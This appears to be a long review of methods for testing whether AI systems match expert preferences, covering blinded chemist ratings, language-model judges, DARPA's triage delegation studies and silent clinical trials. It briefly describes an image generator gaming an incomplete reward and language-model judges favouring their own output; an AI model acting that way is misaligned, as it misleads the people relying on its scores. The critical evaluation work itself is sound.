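The team therefore asked nine organic chemists with PhDs, four at Microsoft and five from pharmaceutical companies, to compare pairs of reactions for making the same molecule. The reactions came from the record, RetroChimera, its two component models and a dummy program that applied only rare reaction rules. The chemists did not know which source each reaction came from, and the order within each pair was random. The team left out pairs in which both sources gave the same reaction. It counted a rating of "both good" or "both bad" as half a win for each side, so the results do not show how often the chemists found a reaction acceptable.

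The chemists rejected the dummy's suggestion in over 93% of the 46 pairs that contained one. If they always rejected it when paying attention and picked at random otherwise, fewer than 14% of those answers were guesses. Most of the dummy's suggestions were nonsense, so this control shows that the chemists were paying attention, but not that they could tell a good reaction from a slightly worse one. A second baseline with subtler faults would have tested that ability.

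From 599 comparisons, Maziarz and colleagues estimated that chemists would prefer RetroChimera's top suggestion to the recorded reaction about 64% of the time, significantly more than half. RetroChimera also did better than its component models, but not significantly. Some pairs had too few direct comparisons to be conclusive alone, and the team combined the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model. The estimate therefore depends partly on the model's assumption that the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C.

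The team describes no adjustment for clustering by rater. If the nine chemists contributed equally, a within-rater correlation of 0.2 would mean that all 599 comparisons carry only as much information as about 42 independent ones. The 64% would then have a margin of about 14 points, so the interval would just include 50%. With a correlation of 0.05, the margin would be 8 points. Both margins would actually be wider, because only some of the comparisons set RetroChimera's top suggestion against the record. Publishing each chemist's preference rate would show how much clustering affects the margin.

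The recorded reaction is also an imperfect stand-in for an expert's recommendation. Some records contain errors, such as a missing ingredient or the wrong three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, and the team found examples where RetroChimera instead gave the reaction a chemist would expect. If raters prefer the program's reaction to such a record, that suggests the program has learned to ignore the records' errors, but it is weaker evidence that the program matches a chemist planning the synthesis.

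### Telling machine-made molecules from real ones

Some researchers ask experts to identify the machine's work instead of rating it. In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. The agent designed compounds for nine past drug projects at GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. The researchers gave it a starting compound and four related ones from each project and held back the rest.

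Four chemists each answered 28 blinded questions. In 12 of them, they saw one of the agent's compounds beside a similar one held back from the project and had to pick the AI-generated one. In another 11, they were given a goal, such as better solubility, and chose which of three compounds to test next. One compound was real, one came directly from the language model, and one came from a separate molecule generator that the agent controlled. In the last five, they rated the agent's reasoning about structure and activity as supported, plausible but incomplete, or unsupported.

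The four chemists, individually or combined, did not identify the AI-generated compounds detectably more often than chance. They did not favour any source when choosing what to test next, and found the reasoning broadly plausible but incomplete.

Twelve questions are too few to show that a chemist can't tell the agent's compounds from real ones. A chemist would need at least 10 right answers to do clearly better than chance, and one who could spot the agent's compound 70% of the time would get that many only about one time in four. Even with all 48 answers pooled, the test would miss a true success rate of 60% more often than not. The 11 choices per chemist are similarly imprecise. Even if all 44 were independent, a source chosen a third of the time would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The questions also included no deliberately poor compounds, so a reader cannot tell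 whether the agent's designs were as good as the real ones or whether the chemists could not judge compounds from the structures shown.

A compound can look as if it came from a drug project without being worth making. Llompart and colleagues found that the agent met its goals only when the models predicting the compounds' properties were reliable. The team had predicted properties for the agent's compounds but no measurements, so the chemists' failure to spot those compounds doesn't show whether they would work.

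### A physiotherapist who chose first

When experts choose before seeing the system's recommendation, a small set of options is convenient because evaluators don't have to define a near miss. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for people relearning arm movements after a stroke. The patients play computer games that exercise the arm and hand. After each session, the planner recommends keeping the same game, switching to another of the same type, moving up to a harder type or going back to an easier one. It learned its policy in a simulator from a reward function that adds 50 points for an improving trend and subtracts 150 for low success at high difficulty.

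A physiotherapist with experience of the system reviewed 72 cases. Half were real sessions from three healthy adults, which the physiotherapist watched on video. The other half were computer-generated, with the performance levels and trend given as values. In each case, the physiotherapist picked one of the four actions, then saw the planner's choice and said whether they agreed with it. The physiotherapist agreed in 63 cases (87.5%). This figure appears to include cases where their first choice matched the planner's, but the paper does not report those separately from cases where they agreed only after seeing the planner's choice.

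If the physiotherapist had chosen each of the four actions as often as the planner did on the real sessions, the two would have agreed about 30% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.82. If the 72 cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval for agreement is 78% to 93%. This interval applies only to this physiotherapist and similar cases, not to other physiotherapists or to stroke patients, who may tire sooner and improve more slowly.

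The same physiotherapist had helped to set the reward function, which Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. This makes the review resemble a planted-preference test with a real person, since it checks whether the planner turned one expert's priorities into decisions that the expert recognises. The physiotherapist had also examined the planner's policy before judging the cases, so they may have known what it tended to recommend, even though they did not know its answer to a particular case.

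Retraining the planner from a different random start changed its recommendation in about 18% of possible situations. Some of those situations may be rare, but another version of the planner could have agreed with the physiotherapist more or less often. Separate results for the videos and the computer-generated cases would also have been useful, because the videos showed the physiotherapist details that the planner lacked, while in the generated cases both saw the same kind of summary. Lower agreement on the videos would suggest that some of those details mattered.

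### Small checks in papers on reward learning

Many papers on reward learning rely mainly on automatic scores and add only a small human check. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road robot using people's choices between routes and the reasons they gave. Three annotators then compared routes labelled A and B without knowing which policy had produced each, and could skip a pair. Adding the reasons raised the annotators' preference for the robot's routes from 33% to 65% at one setting and from 23% to 67% at another.

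Nayak and colleagues calculated a separate rate for each annotator, which accounts for the clustering of ratings by annotator. For the 65% figure, they report a standard deviation of about 7 points across the three annotators, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points. They do not say how many pairs each annotator judged, or whether the annotators had also supplied the training choices. A version trained without reasons, but with a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards, scored 68% and 82% at the same two settings. The ratings therefore support changing the basic method but do not show that adding reasons is the best change.

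In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models for tasks such as writing and decision support. They used language models as judges and also asked three ordinary users to compare replies blind. They describe the human judgments as only "an auxiliary sanity check" and say that stronger conclusions would need a larger study with experts. That description is fair, but a reader who sees only the words "human evaluation" could think the check is stronger evidence than it is.

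Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) needed human judgment more in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, where they trained image generators on preferences about the text in pictures. One existing method raised an automatic score for correct text from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered a learned score of overall appeal from 8.68 to 6.83. Optimising against an incomplete reward can cause this kind of failure. Their own method raised both scores, and in a comparison on 30 prompts people generally preferred the look of its images. If each prompt received one judgment, a 65% preference would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

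The raters' independence matters as well as their number. In the flat-band study, an author was the only judge of the generated crystals. Blinding hides the name of the new method, but an author may still recognise its style or share the taste that shaped the reward function.

### Language models as raters

Experts' time is expensive, so some researchers have language models do the rating. In *Beyond SMILES*, Wijaya (2026) tested how well a model's ratings match an expert's in drug discovery, though the study rated answers to questions rather than recommendations. Four language models each answered 100 questions, half about peptides (short chains of amino acids) and half about conventional small-molecule drugs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers from 0 (wrong) to 3 (expert-level). An expert then scored 80 of the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

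The expert's and the model's scores had a weighted kappa of only 0.22. This measure of agreement weights a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The model gave the higher score in 81% of disagreements, mostly at the boundary between correct and expert-level. When a second model, Claude Opus, scored 40 of the answers, its kappa with the first model was 0.78, because the two models shared a standard that differed from the expert's.

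Because only one expert rated the answers, it is unclear whether the model was too lenient or the expert unusually strict. Most answers also scored 2 or 3, and kappa tends to be low when scores cover a narrow range. Wijaya argues that the difference in strictness does not affect the main comparison, between peptide and small-molecule questions, because the same judge scored both. This holds if the judge is equally lenient towards both. But a lenient judge is a poor guide to whether an expert would find a recommendation acceptable, and a judge that favours one source of recommendations cannot compare sources fairly.

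Language models used as judges tend to favour their own output, even over work that people consider just as good. Removing names and labels may not prevent this, because a model may favour qualities that its own output tends to have. Researchers should therefore not use a model to judge whether experts would prefer its recommendations to those of a colleague.

More detailed instructions can make model judges more accurate. Weng and colleagues gave a judge criteria written in advance for each prompt, then combined its scores on those criteria with an overall score and computer checks of requirements such as length. This raised the judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1. That score measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, so the gain does not show that the judge's ratings would be closer to endocrinologists' ratings of advice about insulin.

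Specialised automatic judges can also give conflicting scores. Maziarz and colleagues used one program that predicts what a set of ingredients would produce and another that estimates whether a reaction is feasible. They adjusted both to accept about 95% of recorded reactions. Both programs scored RetroChimera's alternative suggestions above those of one of its component models, but the first program gave the other component much higher scores than the second did. Researchers can still use automatic judges to score many cases with little effort if experts rate a random subset blind, including outputs that the system produces after optimisation. Researchers can then measure how far the automatic scores depart from the experts' and whether the gap differs between sources.

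### What raters cannot see

A blinded rating shows that an expert endorsed an option as the researchers presented it. The expert does not have to answer for the choice, which may make an unfamiliar option easier to accept. For example, physicians in a radiotherapy study chose machine-made plans less often once the plans were for patients about to be treated. Researchers can make the task more realistic by recruiting raters who regularly treat such patients and asking them to write the order they would sign, but the raters still have no real responsibility for the choice.

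Raters also see one decision at a time, while treatment is a sequence. An increase of two units of insulin may be acceptable at every visit, yet ten such increases could leave a patient on a dangerous dose. Showing raters a whole course of treatment helps, but someone has to predict how the patient would respond, and the rating then depends on that prediction. With past cases, researchers can compare the ratings with what happened to patients who received the recommended treatment, although those patients may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. In chemistry, researchers can make a random sample of the proposed compounds and test whether the ones experts preferred are better.

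Information missing from the display is a harder problem, because it can produce agreement as well as disagreement. If a patient has been skipping his evening tablets and neither the software nor the rater has that information, both may recommend a higher dose, and the study will count the recommendation as a success. Raters should be able to say when they need more information and what they would ask for. They can also judge each case twice, first with only the information the system had and then with the full record. If a rater accepts a recommendation the first time and rejects it the second, the system probably lacked information. If she rejects it both times, the system may have inferred her preferences wrongly.

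## Asking experts whether they would hand over the decision

A delegation test measures an expert's willingness to hand over a decision, which means accepting choices she has not yet seen. An expert who approves a recommendation has judged only the option in front of her.

The main studies of this kind come from In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Most of the work concerns battlefield triage, where experts disagree and there is no single right answer. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it gave the example of two seasoned leaders making different tactical decisions in the same situation. An algorithm that disagrees with one of them may agree with the other, so the researchers compare it with the particular person who would be delegating. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult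 decisions to an algorithm.

### Setting a program to match a medic

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, first measure four attributes of each medic with triage scenarios:

- *Merit focus* is how far the medic prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far the medic prioritises patients with closer ties to the medic's own military unit.
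- *Personal safety* is how far the medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- *Search or stay* is how far the medic prioritises looking for more casualties over treating those already found.

A scenario in Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues' *ALIGN* (2025) shows how an attribute like merit focus can change a decision. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. A language model with no instructions about values selects the thief for treatment first. When told to give weight to moral merit, the same model selects the other person first.

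Kitware builds some of the programme's software, and its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how the company steers such choices. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option whose rating is closest to a target. If the target for merit focus is 0.8 and the options rate 0.9 and 0.3, it picks the first. The calculation has no separate term for how many patients survive, so it relies on every option being medically defensible.

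McVay and colleagues choose two targets for each medic, the best and worst matches for the medic's attributes. The medic then sees decisions from a matched program, an opposed program and a baseline, and rates how much they trust each. The medic must also choose either the matched program or the baseline as a delegate.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier In the Moment studies in which participants didn't know whether a person or a program had made the decisions. As in a blinded rating study, this keeps their general feelings about AI out of the answers, but it also means they never agreed to delegate to software. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting research on whether people prefer to delegate to a human or a machine,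 so the effect of revealing the source is hard to predict.

### The alignment score

The *alignment score* measures how closely a program's decisions resemble the medic's. McVay and colleagues define it only as the relationship between the medic's decisions in the attribute assessment and the program's decisions. Cohn and colleagues give an exact version. They first tried describing each person's attribute with a single number, but the scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions written to match perfectly. They therefore turned each person's answers into a probability distribution $P$, did the same for the program's decisions to get $Q$, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

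$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so a lower value means better alignment. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, and in 80% of scenarios a medic picks the one that saves more lives. A program that picks it 80% of the time has a divergence of 0, one that picks it half the time has 0.07, and one that picks it 20% of the time has 0.28.

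This measure compares how often the medic and the program choose each option overall, rather than their decisions in individual scenarios. If both pick the life-saving option in half of the scenarios, the divergence is 0 even if they never make the same choice in the same scenario.

The number of scenarios also matters. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person and scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in their first structured test of trust. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. The researchers measured two attributes, the weight each person gave to saving the most lives and the weight they gave to patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

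In a follow-up with revised scenarios, alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. After the researchers changed how they scored the attributes, alignment predicted trust for both. Changing the method after seeing a disappointing result makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect, so this finding needed a test on new data.

### Sixty-four military medical personnel

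McVay and colleagues provide new data, but on different attributes. Their slides are undated, but the timetable in MHSRS's *Breakout Sessions* (2026) lists the talk for 5 August 2026, at a US military medical research symposium. The Military Health System's *Top military health official kicks off annual symposium* (2026) confirms that the event opened in Florida two days earlier.

The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were emergency medical technicians, nurses or physician assistants. The main analyses cover 64 people.

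Alignment and trust correlated at .22 when the programs matched or opposed a single attribute (189 observations from 63 people) and at .23 with several attributes at once (256 observations from 64 people). Alignment also predicted whom the medics would choose as a delegate, with an odds ratio of 2.75. They chose the matched program over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, which equals Kitware's stated goal for the programme's second phase of raising this preference from 60% to 85%.

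The basic finding predates August 2026. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) was published online in a journal on 28 October 2025. Five months earlier, Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) had presented *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* at a conference. Summerville and Leung, who both worked on the conference paper, also worked on the study that McVay presented. Anyone combining the three reports should first check whether they share participants, because reports on the same people are not independent confirmations.

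### A weak correlation and a lopsided choice

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. For correlations of .22 and .23, that is about 5%. The other 95% of the variation in trust includes differences in how trusting the medics are in general, how they use the rating scale and what else they noticed about the decisions.

Measurement error may have lowered the observed correlation of .22. If alignment and trust each had a reliability of 0.6, the correlation without that error would be .22/0.6, or .37, which would account for about 13% of the variation. But McVay and colleagues showed each medic the best and worst matches from their set of targets, and the correlation would probably be lower among programs with less extreme differences.

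A correlation this weak is consistent with a preference of 85%. If half of the ratings concerned the matched program and half the baseline, a correlation of .22 would put their average ratings 0.45 standard deviations apart. One medic's rating of the matched program would then be higher than another medic's rating of the baseline only about 63% of the time. In a forced choice, the same medic judges both programs, so it doesn't matter that some medics are more trusting than others. Even a slight preference can then decide the choice, so the 85% does not show how strong the medics' preferences were.

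The direction of the preference is clear. The 85% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if all the choices are independent, and about 9 points if each medic made the same choice all four times. Both figures assume that the 85% comes from the same 256 observations as the odds ratio.

The odds ratio means that each extra unit of alignment multiplies the odds of choosing the matched program by 2.75. For a medic who was equally likely to choose either program, one more unit would raise the chance of choosing the matched one to 73%. But the slides don't define the size of a unit, so we can tell little from the ratio about how large the effect is.

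Matching also increases trust among people with no expertise. Smith and colleagues tested 263 civilians without medical or triage training and found that the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the program's decision matched the participant's own. An untrained person's agreement is little evidence that a decision is good. A medic's trust in a matched program may likewise reflect the program's agreement with the medic rather than its skill at triage.

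### What beating the baseline shows

In *ALIGN*, the baseline is a language model that chooses the most appropriate option without a target for its values. Ravichandran and colleagues tested each attribute in their medical scenarios with both a high and a low target. A program that ignores the target gives the same answer both times, so it will usually match one target and miss the other. The four baseline models therefore averaged 49–50% accuracy, while the same models averaged 66–75% when told the target. Beating a baseline on this measure mainly shows that a program can adjust to the target it is given.

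The medics' choice of delegate is better evidence, because they could have preferred the baseline or had no preference. But the baseline, a language model with no information about the medic, is easier to beat than a respected colleague would be. The medics should also be able to keep the decision themselves. Otherwise, a medic who distrusts both programs has to pick one and is counted as supporting it.

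Another useful competitor would be a program set to the average medic, because a preference that most medics share can look like a preference for a personal match. For example, eight medics out of ten might treat the worst injured first and the other two might favour patients who were not to blame, but all ten might prefer to delegate to a program that treats the worst injured first. If each medic chooses between a program that matches their own decisions and one that opposes them, eight of the ten will choose the matched program. If trust is scored only as high or low, its correlation with alignment is .6, although no medic's trust depended on their own attributes.

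To rule this out, researchers can check whether medics with unusual attributes also prefer the program that matches them. They can also compare one program's ratings from medics it matches with its ratings from medics it opposes. The slides report only the overall relationship. If the average program did just as well, the developers could build one program for a panel of medics, without a separate target for each person.

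### Whether four attributes describe a medic

The researchers, not the medics, chose which attributes to measure. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* describes how an In the Moment team drew up an earlier list of six attributes from published research and interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists wrote scenarios to bring out those attributes and labelled the possible answers. At least one other researcher reviewed each label.

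The list has changed several times since. Cohn and colleagues tried willingness to deny care, mission success and orthodoxy, among others, before settling on lives saved and quality of life. None of the four attributes in the 2026 results shares a name with any of these. Such changes are normal in early research, but they mean the studies do not all test the same description of a medic.

Scenarios built around chosen attributes are also unlikely to reveal other differences between medics. One medic might care most about which casualties a helicopter can reach, while another ignores this. If their four scores are the same, the software will treat them as interchangeable. Researchers could measure this problem with held-out prediction. They would use the four scores to predict each medic's choices in new scenarios written by outside triage experts, then compare the accuracy with how often the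 medic makes the same choice when a scenario is repeated.

McVay and colleagues did check whether the scores predict behaviour in virtual reality, where participants made more open-ended and realistic triage decisions. The scores predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged casualties. There were also effects involving proximity and threats. This suggests the attributes aren't just a product of multiple-choice questions. But the slides give no effect sizes, so the scores might explain most of the behaviour or very little of it. If the researchers tested all four attributes against all five kinds of behaviour, they would expect about one of the 20 links to look significant by chance.

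British trials could show whether the approach works in another country's forces. In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, Dstl, the UK defence laboratory, describes trials it ran in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025 using DARPA's methods. The researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose attributes either matched or opposed their own, and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

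The British trials covered merit focus and affiliation focus, as the American study did, but replaced the other two attributes with quality of life and number of lives saved. Dstl's account, published on 26 March 2026, contains no results.

### Should software favour the medic's own unit?

Even a correctly inferred preference may be one that software should not copy. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* defines fairness as treating people the same way, whatever group they belong to, and gives favouring one's own group as an example of unfairness. Affiliation focus, which software is meant to match, is much the same tendency. A program set to match a medic who strongly favours their own unit could score well on alignment and trust while prioritising a comrade over a more badly wounded stranger. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order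 of treatment for wounded soldiers.

Copying the medic may still be justified. The medic may remain responsible for the delegated decision, and may refuse to delegate to a program with different priorities. Dstl's version of the question also concerns casualties with comparable injuries, where favouring one does less medical harm. But a program that chooses the option closest to a target might show the same favouritism when injuries are not comparable.

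The medic's answers also don't show that the medic wants the tendency copied. The medic might see it as a weakness and be glad to have a delegate without it. Researchers could describe the pattern to the medic and ask. They could also measure affiliation focus but leave it out of the program's target. Any drop in willingness to delegate would then show how much less the medic trusts the fairer program. Leaving affiliation focus out seems the better default for treatment order.

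### Accuracy and reach

Even an agent with exactly the right values can make bad decisions if it misjudges the facts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether to delegate depends on the agent's accuracy, its values and its *reach*, meaning the actions available to it.

They first ask when a person should prefer to delegate every possible decision. If the person and the agent share the same values, this requires *total trust*. Let $X$ be any uncertain quantity, such as the number of survivors. For every $X$ and every threshold $t$, the person's expectations must satisfy

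$$E_{\text{person}}\big[X \mid E_{\text{agent}}(X) \ge t\big] \ge t.$$

For example, if a medic learns that the program expects at least eight survivors, the medic must also expect at least eight. When their values may differ, the program must also share any preference between two actions that the medic would have after learning exactly what the program believes and values. The proof assumes a rich range of possible actions and an agent that maximises expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems based on neural networks may not behave that way.

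The requirements are looser when the person delegates only a particular kind of decision. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it closed and get nothing. Always opening it earns her 2 points on average. Bob can choose for her after learning one amount that the box does not contain. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her 2.33 points on average.

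But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 points higher or 3 points lower than Alice's, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens a box that she would want closed, or leaves closed one that she would want opened. Her average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If his payoff had differed from hers by less than a point in either direction, he would have made the same choices as with shared values, and she should have delegated.

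In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice and differs only in reach, because he can open two good boxes that she cannot. The average payoff is 0.67 points across her three boxes and 1.9 across his five, so she should delegate to him even if he charges her a point.

In triage, a program might be able to monitor 50 casualties at once. Dstl expects that greater confidence in delegating could allow medics to triage and treat larger groups more quickly. In return, a medic might reasonably accept priorities somewhat different from their own. But a program that can order evacuations can also make worse mistakes than one that only suggests treatments.

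In the Moment's scenarios give the program and the medic the same options, and have no right answer to measure accuracy against. This isolates the effect of values well, but it leaves out much of what should decide whether to delegate. A fuller experiment would include programs that match or oppose the medic's values and differ in how well they recognise injuries. The medics would see each program's record before choosing. If they still preferred the matched program when it missed more cases of internal bleeding, their willingness to delegate would be a poor reason to put it in charge of patients.

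## Silent deployment: running the system without showing its output

The medics in the delegation studies judged written scenarios that involved no real patients. Silent deployment tests a system on real patients but hides its recommendations from the experts treating them.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital has software that recommends insulin doses for its inpatients. Engineers connect it to the live records, so that it receives blood-sugar readings and prescriptions at the same time as the ward staff. They then freeze the model, its settings and its rules for missing data. If they have to fix a fault partway through, they start collecting results afresh, because pooled results from two versions wouldn't show how well either one performs.

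The software logs each recommendation, with the time and the inputs it used, before the doctor decides. If the software ran later, its inputs might include the doctor's order or a nurse's response to that order, which would cause the same leakage problem as in held-out prediction. The log also records every case where the software failed to produce a recommendation. Nobody who treats the patients can open the log.

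The researchers decide beforehand how close the doctor's dose must be to the system's to count as a match, and how soon after the recommendation the doctor must act. A doctor who raises the dose six hours later may be responding to a new reading. The researchers also need a rule for what to do if someone checking the log sees that a patient is about to receive a dangerous dose, because warning the ward breaks the blinding, but without a warning the patient could die.

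When the study ends, the researchers compare the system's decisions with the doctors' and send a sample of the disagreements to blinded reviewers. The reviewers see only what the doctor could have known at the time, because knowing about a bad outcome can make a reasonable dose look careless.

### Why hiding the output matters

If a doctor sees a recommendation of 14 units and orders 14, she may have wanted that dose anyway, or seeing the recommendation may have anchored her. Silent deployment rules out the second explanation because she never sees the recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) treats decisions made with and without a recommendation as coming from two different processes. Silent deployment observes only decisions made without a recommendation, which are the right ones for testing whether the system has inferred what experts prefer.

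*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that advice can change doctors' decisions even when they don't accept it. Leaving out the cases where doctors followed displayed advice would therefore not remove all of the advice's influence.

### What live data reveal

Stored records are tidier than the data a system receives on a ward. A blood test may be recorded under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the result reached the ward an hour later. A model tested on the stored record can then use that result for a decision the doctor had to make without it. In live use the result is missing, and the software may use yesterday's result instead.

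A weekly plot of agreement will also show when practice changes, for example because the hospital has adopted a new insulin.

The clearest example concerns prediction rather than treatment. *The silent trial* describes a model that identifies infants whose swollen kidneys result from an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 on live cases, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and that the images came in a different format. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of cases, also run silently.

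Some problems appear only when people use the system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that alerts clinicians at Penda Health to possible problems during a visit. By watching clinicians at work, the team discovered that slow clinic systems delayed the tool's feedback, which testing before deployment had not revealed. A silent run on the clinics' own computers could have measured the delay, but it could not have shown whether clinicians would wait for the alert.

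Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who did not have access to it. The log showed which alerts they would have received, so the researchers could compare these clinicians with those who saw the alerts.

### Agreement when most patients need no treatment

On live cases, the usual decision is often to do nothing. Suppose experts treat 15% of patients. A system that never recommends treatment agrees with them 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.

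Now take a system that recommends treatment for 15% of patients and agrees with the experts on 88%. In 1,000 cases, the decisions would be:

| | Experts treat | Experts do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends treatment | 90 | 60 |
| System does not | 60 | 790 |

Chance agreement is $0.15^2 + 0.85^2 = 74.5\%$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.53.$$

The second system's raw agreement is only three points higher, but it identifies 90 of the 150 patients whom the experts treated, while the first identifies none. The second system misses the other 60 and recommends treatment for 60 patients whom the experts did not treat. Researchers should report all four numbers, because a missed treatment and an unnecessary one can do very different amounts of harm.

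As in a rating study, whether 0.53 is good depends on how well doctors agree with each other. Researchers can measure this by asking a second doctor to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first doctor's order.

Small silent trials estimate this kappa too imprecisely to be conclusive. The margin of error is about ±0.25 with 100 independent cases and about ±0.08 with 1,000. Decisions about the same patient are not independent, so fifty of them provide much less information than fifty decisions about different patients.

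### Seventy-five studies and no agreed method

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that hospitals underuse silent trials. They say a silent trial can test data security, the choice of risk thresholds, the fit with existing work and fairness to local patients, as well as accuracy.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) identified 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The studies differed in what they called the method, how they described it and their reasons for using it. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the output against the findings of clinicians on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also contained relatively little about how people would work with the system or about involving those it would affect.

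The lead researchers want firmer rules. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says that some trials relied on measures with no clinical use. Project CANAIRI, the international collaboration that McCradden leads, is preparing guidance on how to run silent trials, and McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run one before adopting an AI tool. No formal guidance existed when the review came out in February 2026, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July review, still describes the method as variable and not yet standardised.

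In the meantime, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* offers general advice. It recommends that researchers check for bias across patient groups during the silent stage and document how the system handles difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians see any output.

### A tumour board that did not see the answer

Silent trials of treatment recommendations, as opposed to diagnoses or risk predictions, seem to be rare. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers from one at Heidelberg University Hospital. The trial tested HemaGuide, a program that recommends treatment for blood cancers using a language model, guideline flowcharts and more than 2,000 earlier cases. Those cases include the decisions of the hospital's tumour boards,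 the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment, so HemaGuide can draw on what these boards have preferred before.

For one month, HemaGuide processed each case the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing the result. Two haematologists then scored how well HemaGuide's recommendation matched the board's decision, giving up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment and four for dosing and risk. A third haematologist settled disagreements. A score of at least eight out of ten counted as a match, so a recommendation could lose half the points for drugs and still pass.

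HemaGuide matched the board in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%), with a 95% interval of about 72% to 90%. Zoller and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.795, but this appears to measure chance-corrected agreement between the two scorers rather than between HemaGuide and the board.

The 64 cases came from 92 consecutive ones. The researchers excluded cases with too little diagnostic information, cases that only presented images, and cases in which the board simply followed enrolment in a clinical trial. Leaving out cases with too little information makes the program look better, because hospitals routinely handle such cases. At worst, if HemaGuide had failed on all 28 excluded cases, its match rate would have been 58%. Its match rate in everyday use is probably below 82.8%.

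The program also read the summaries that physicians had prepared for the meeting. The physicians had already chosen what was relevant, and a doctor with a plan in mind may write a summary that favours it. Working from raw records would be harder.

The study did not measure how often a second board would have matched the first. In a separate exercise with complex cases, resident physicians working alone matched the board's decision about 60% of the time, which suggests the task is hard, although the cases were different. At a second hospital, in Munich, HemaGuide matched 454 of 555 past decisions (81.8%) without any adjustment, so it had not merely learned practices specific to Heidelberg.

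### Reviewing the disagreements

HemaGuide disagreed with the board in 11 cases of the silent trial. In four of them (36%), it chose a different regimen that the guidelines also allowed. The other seven cannot be explained as a choice between acceptable regimens. In the Munich cases, acceptable alternatives made up a larger share of the disagreements (57%).

Sorting disagreements by type explains what happened, but not whose choice was better. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* offers a way to find out, although it used past cases. Staff paired the treatments patients had received with those recommended by Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment software, and set aside the identical pairs. They hid the source of the remaining treatments and put them in random order. Four oncologists then judged whether both treatments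 were acceptable and roughly equivalent, both were acceptable but one was better, only one was acceptable, or neither was.

The four oncologists worked at the hospital whose treatments they were judging, and they reached each verdict by discussion. Shared habits could have biased them towards the local treatment, and a confident colleague could have swayed the others. Reviewers from other hospitals who rated each pair independently before discussing it would give stronger evidence.

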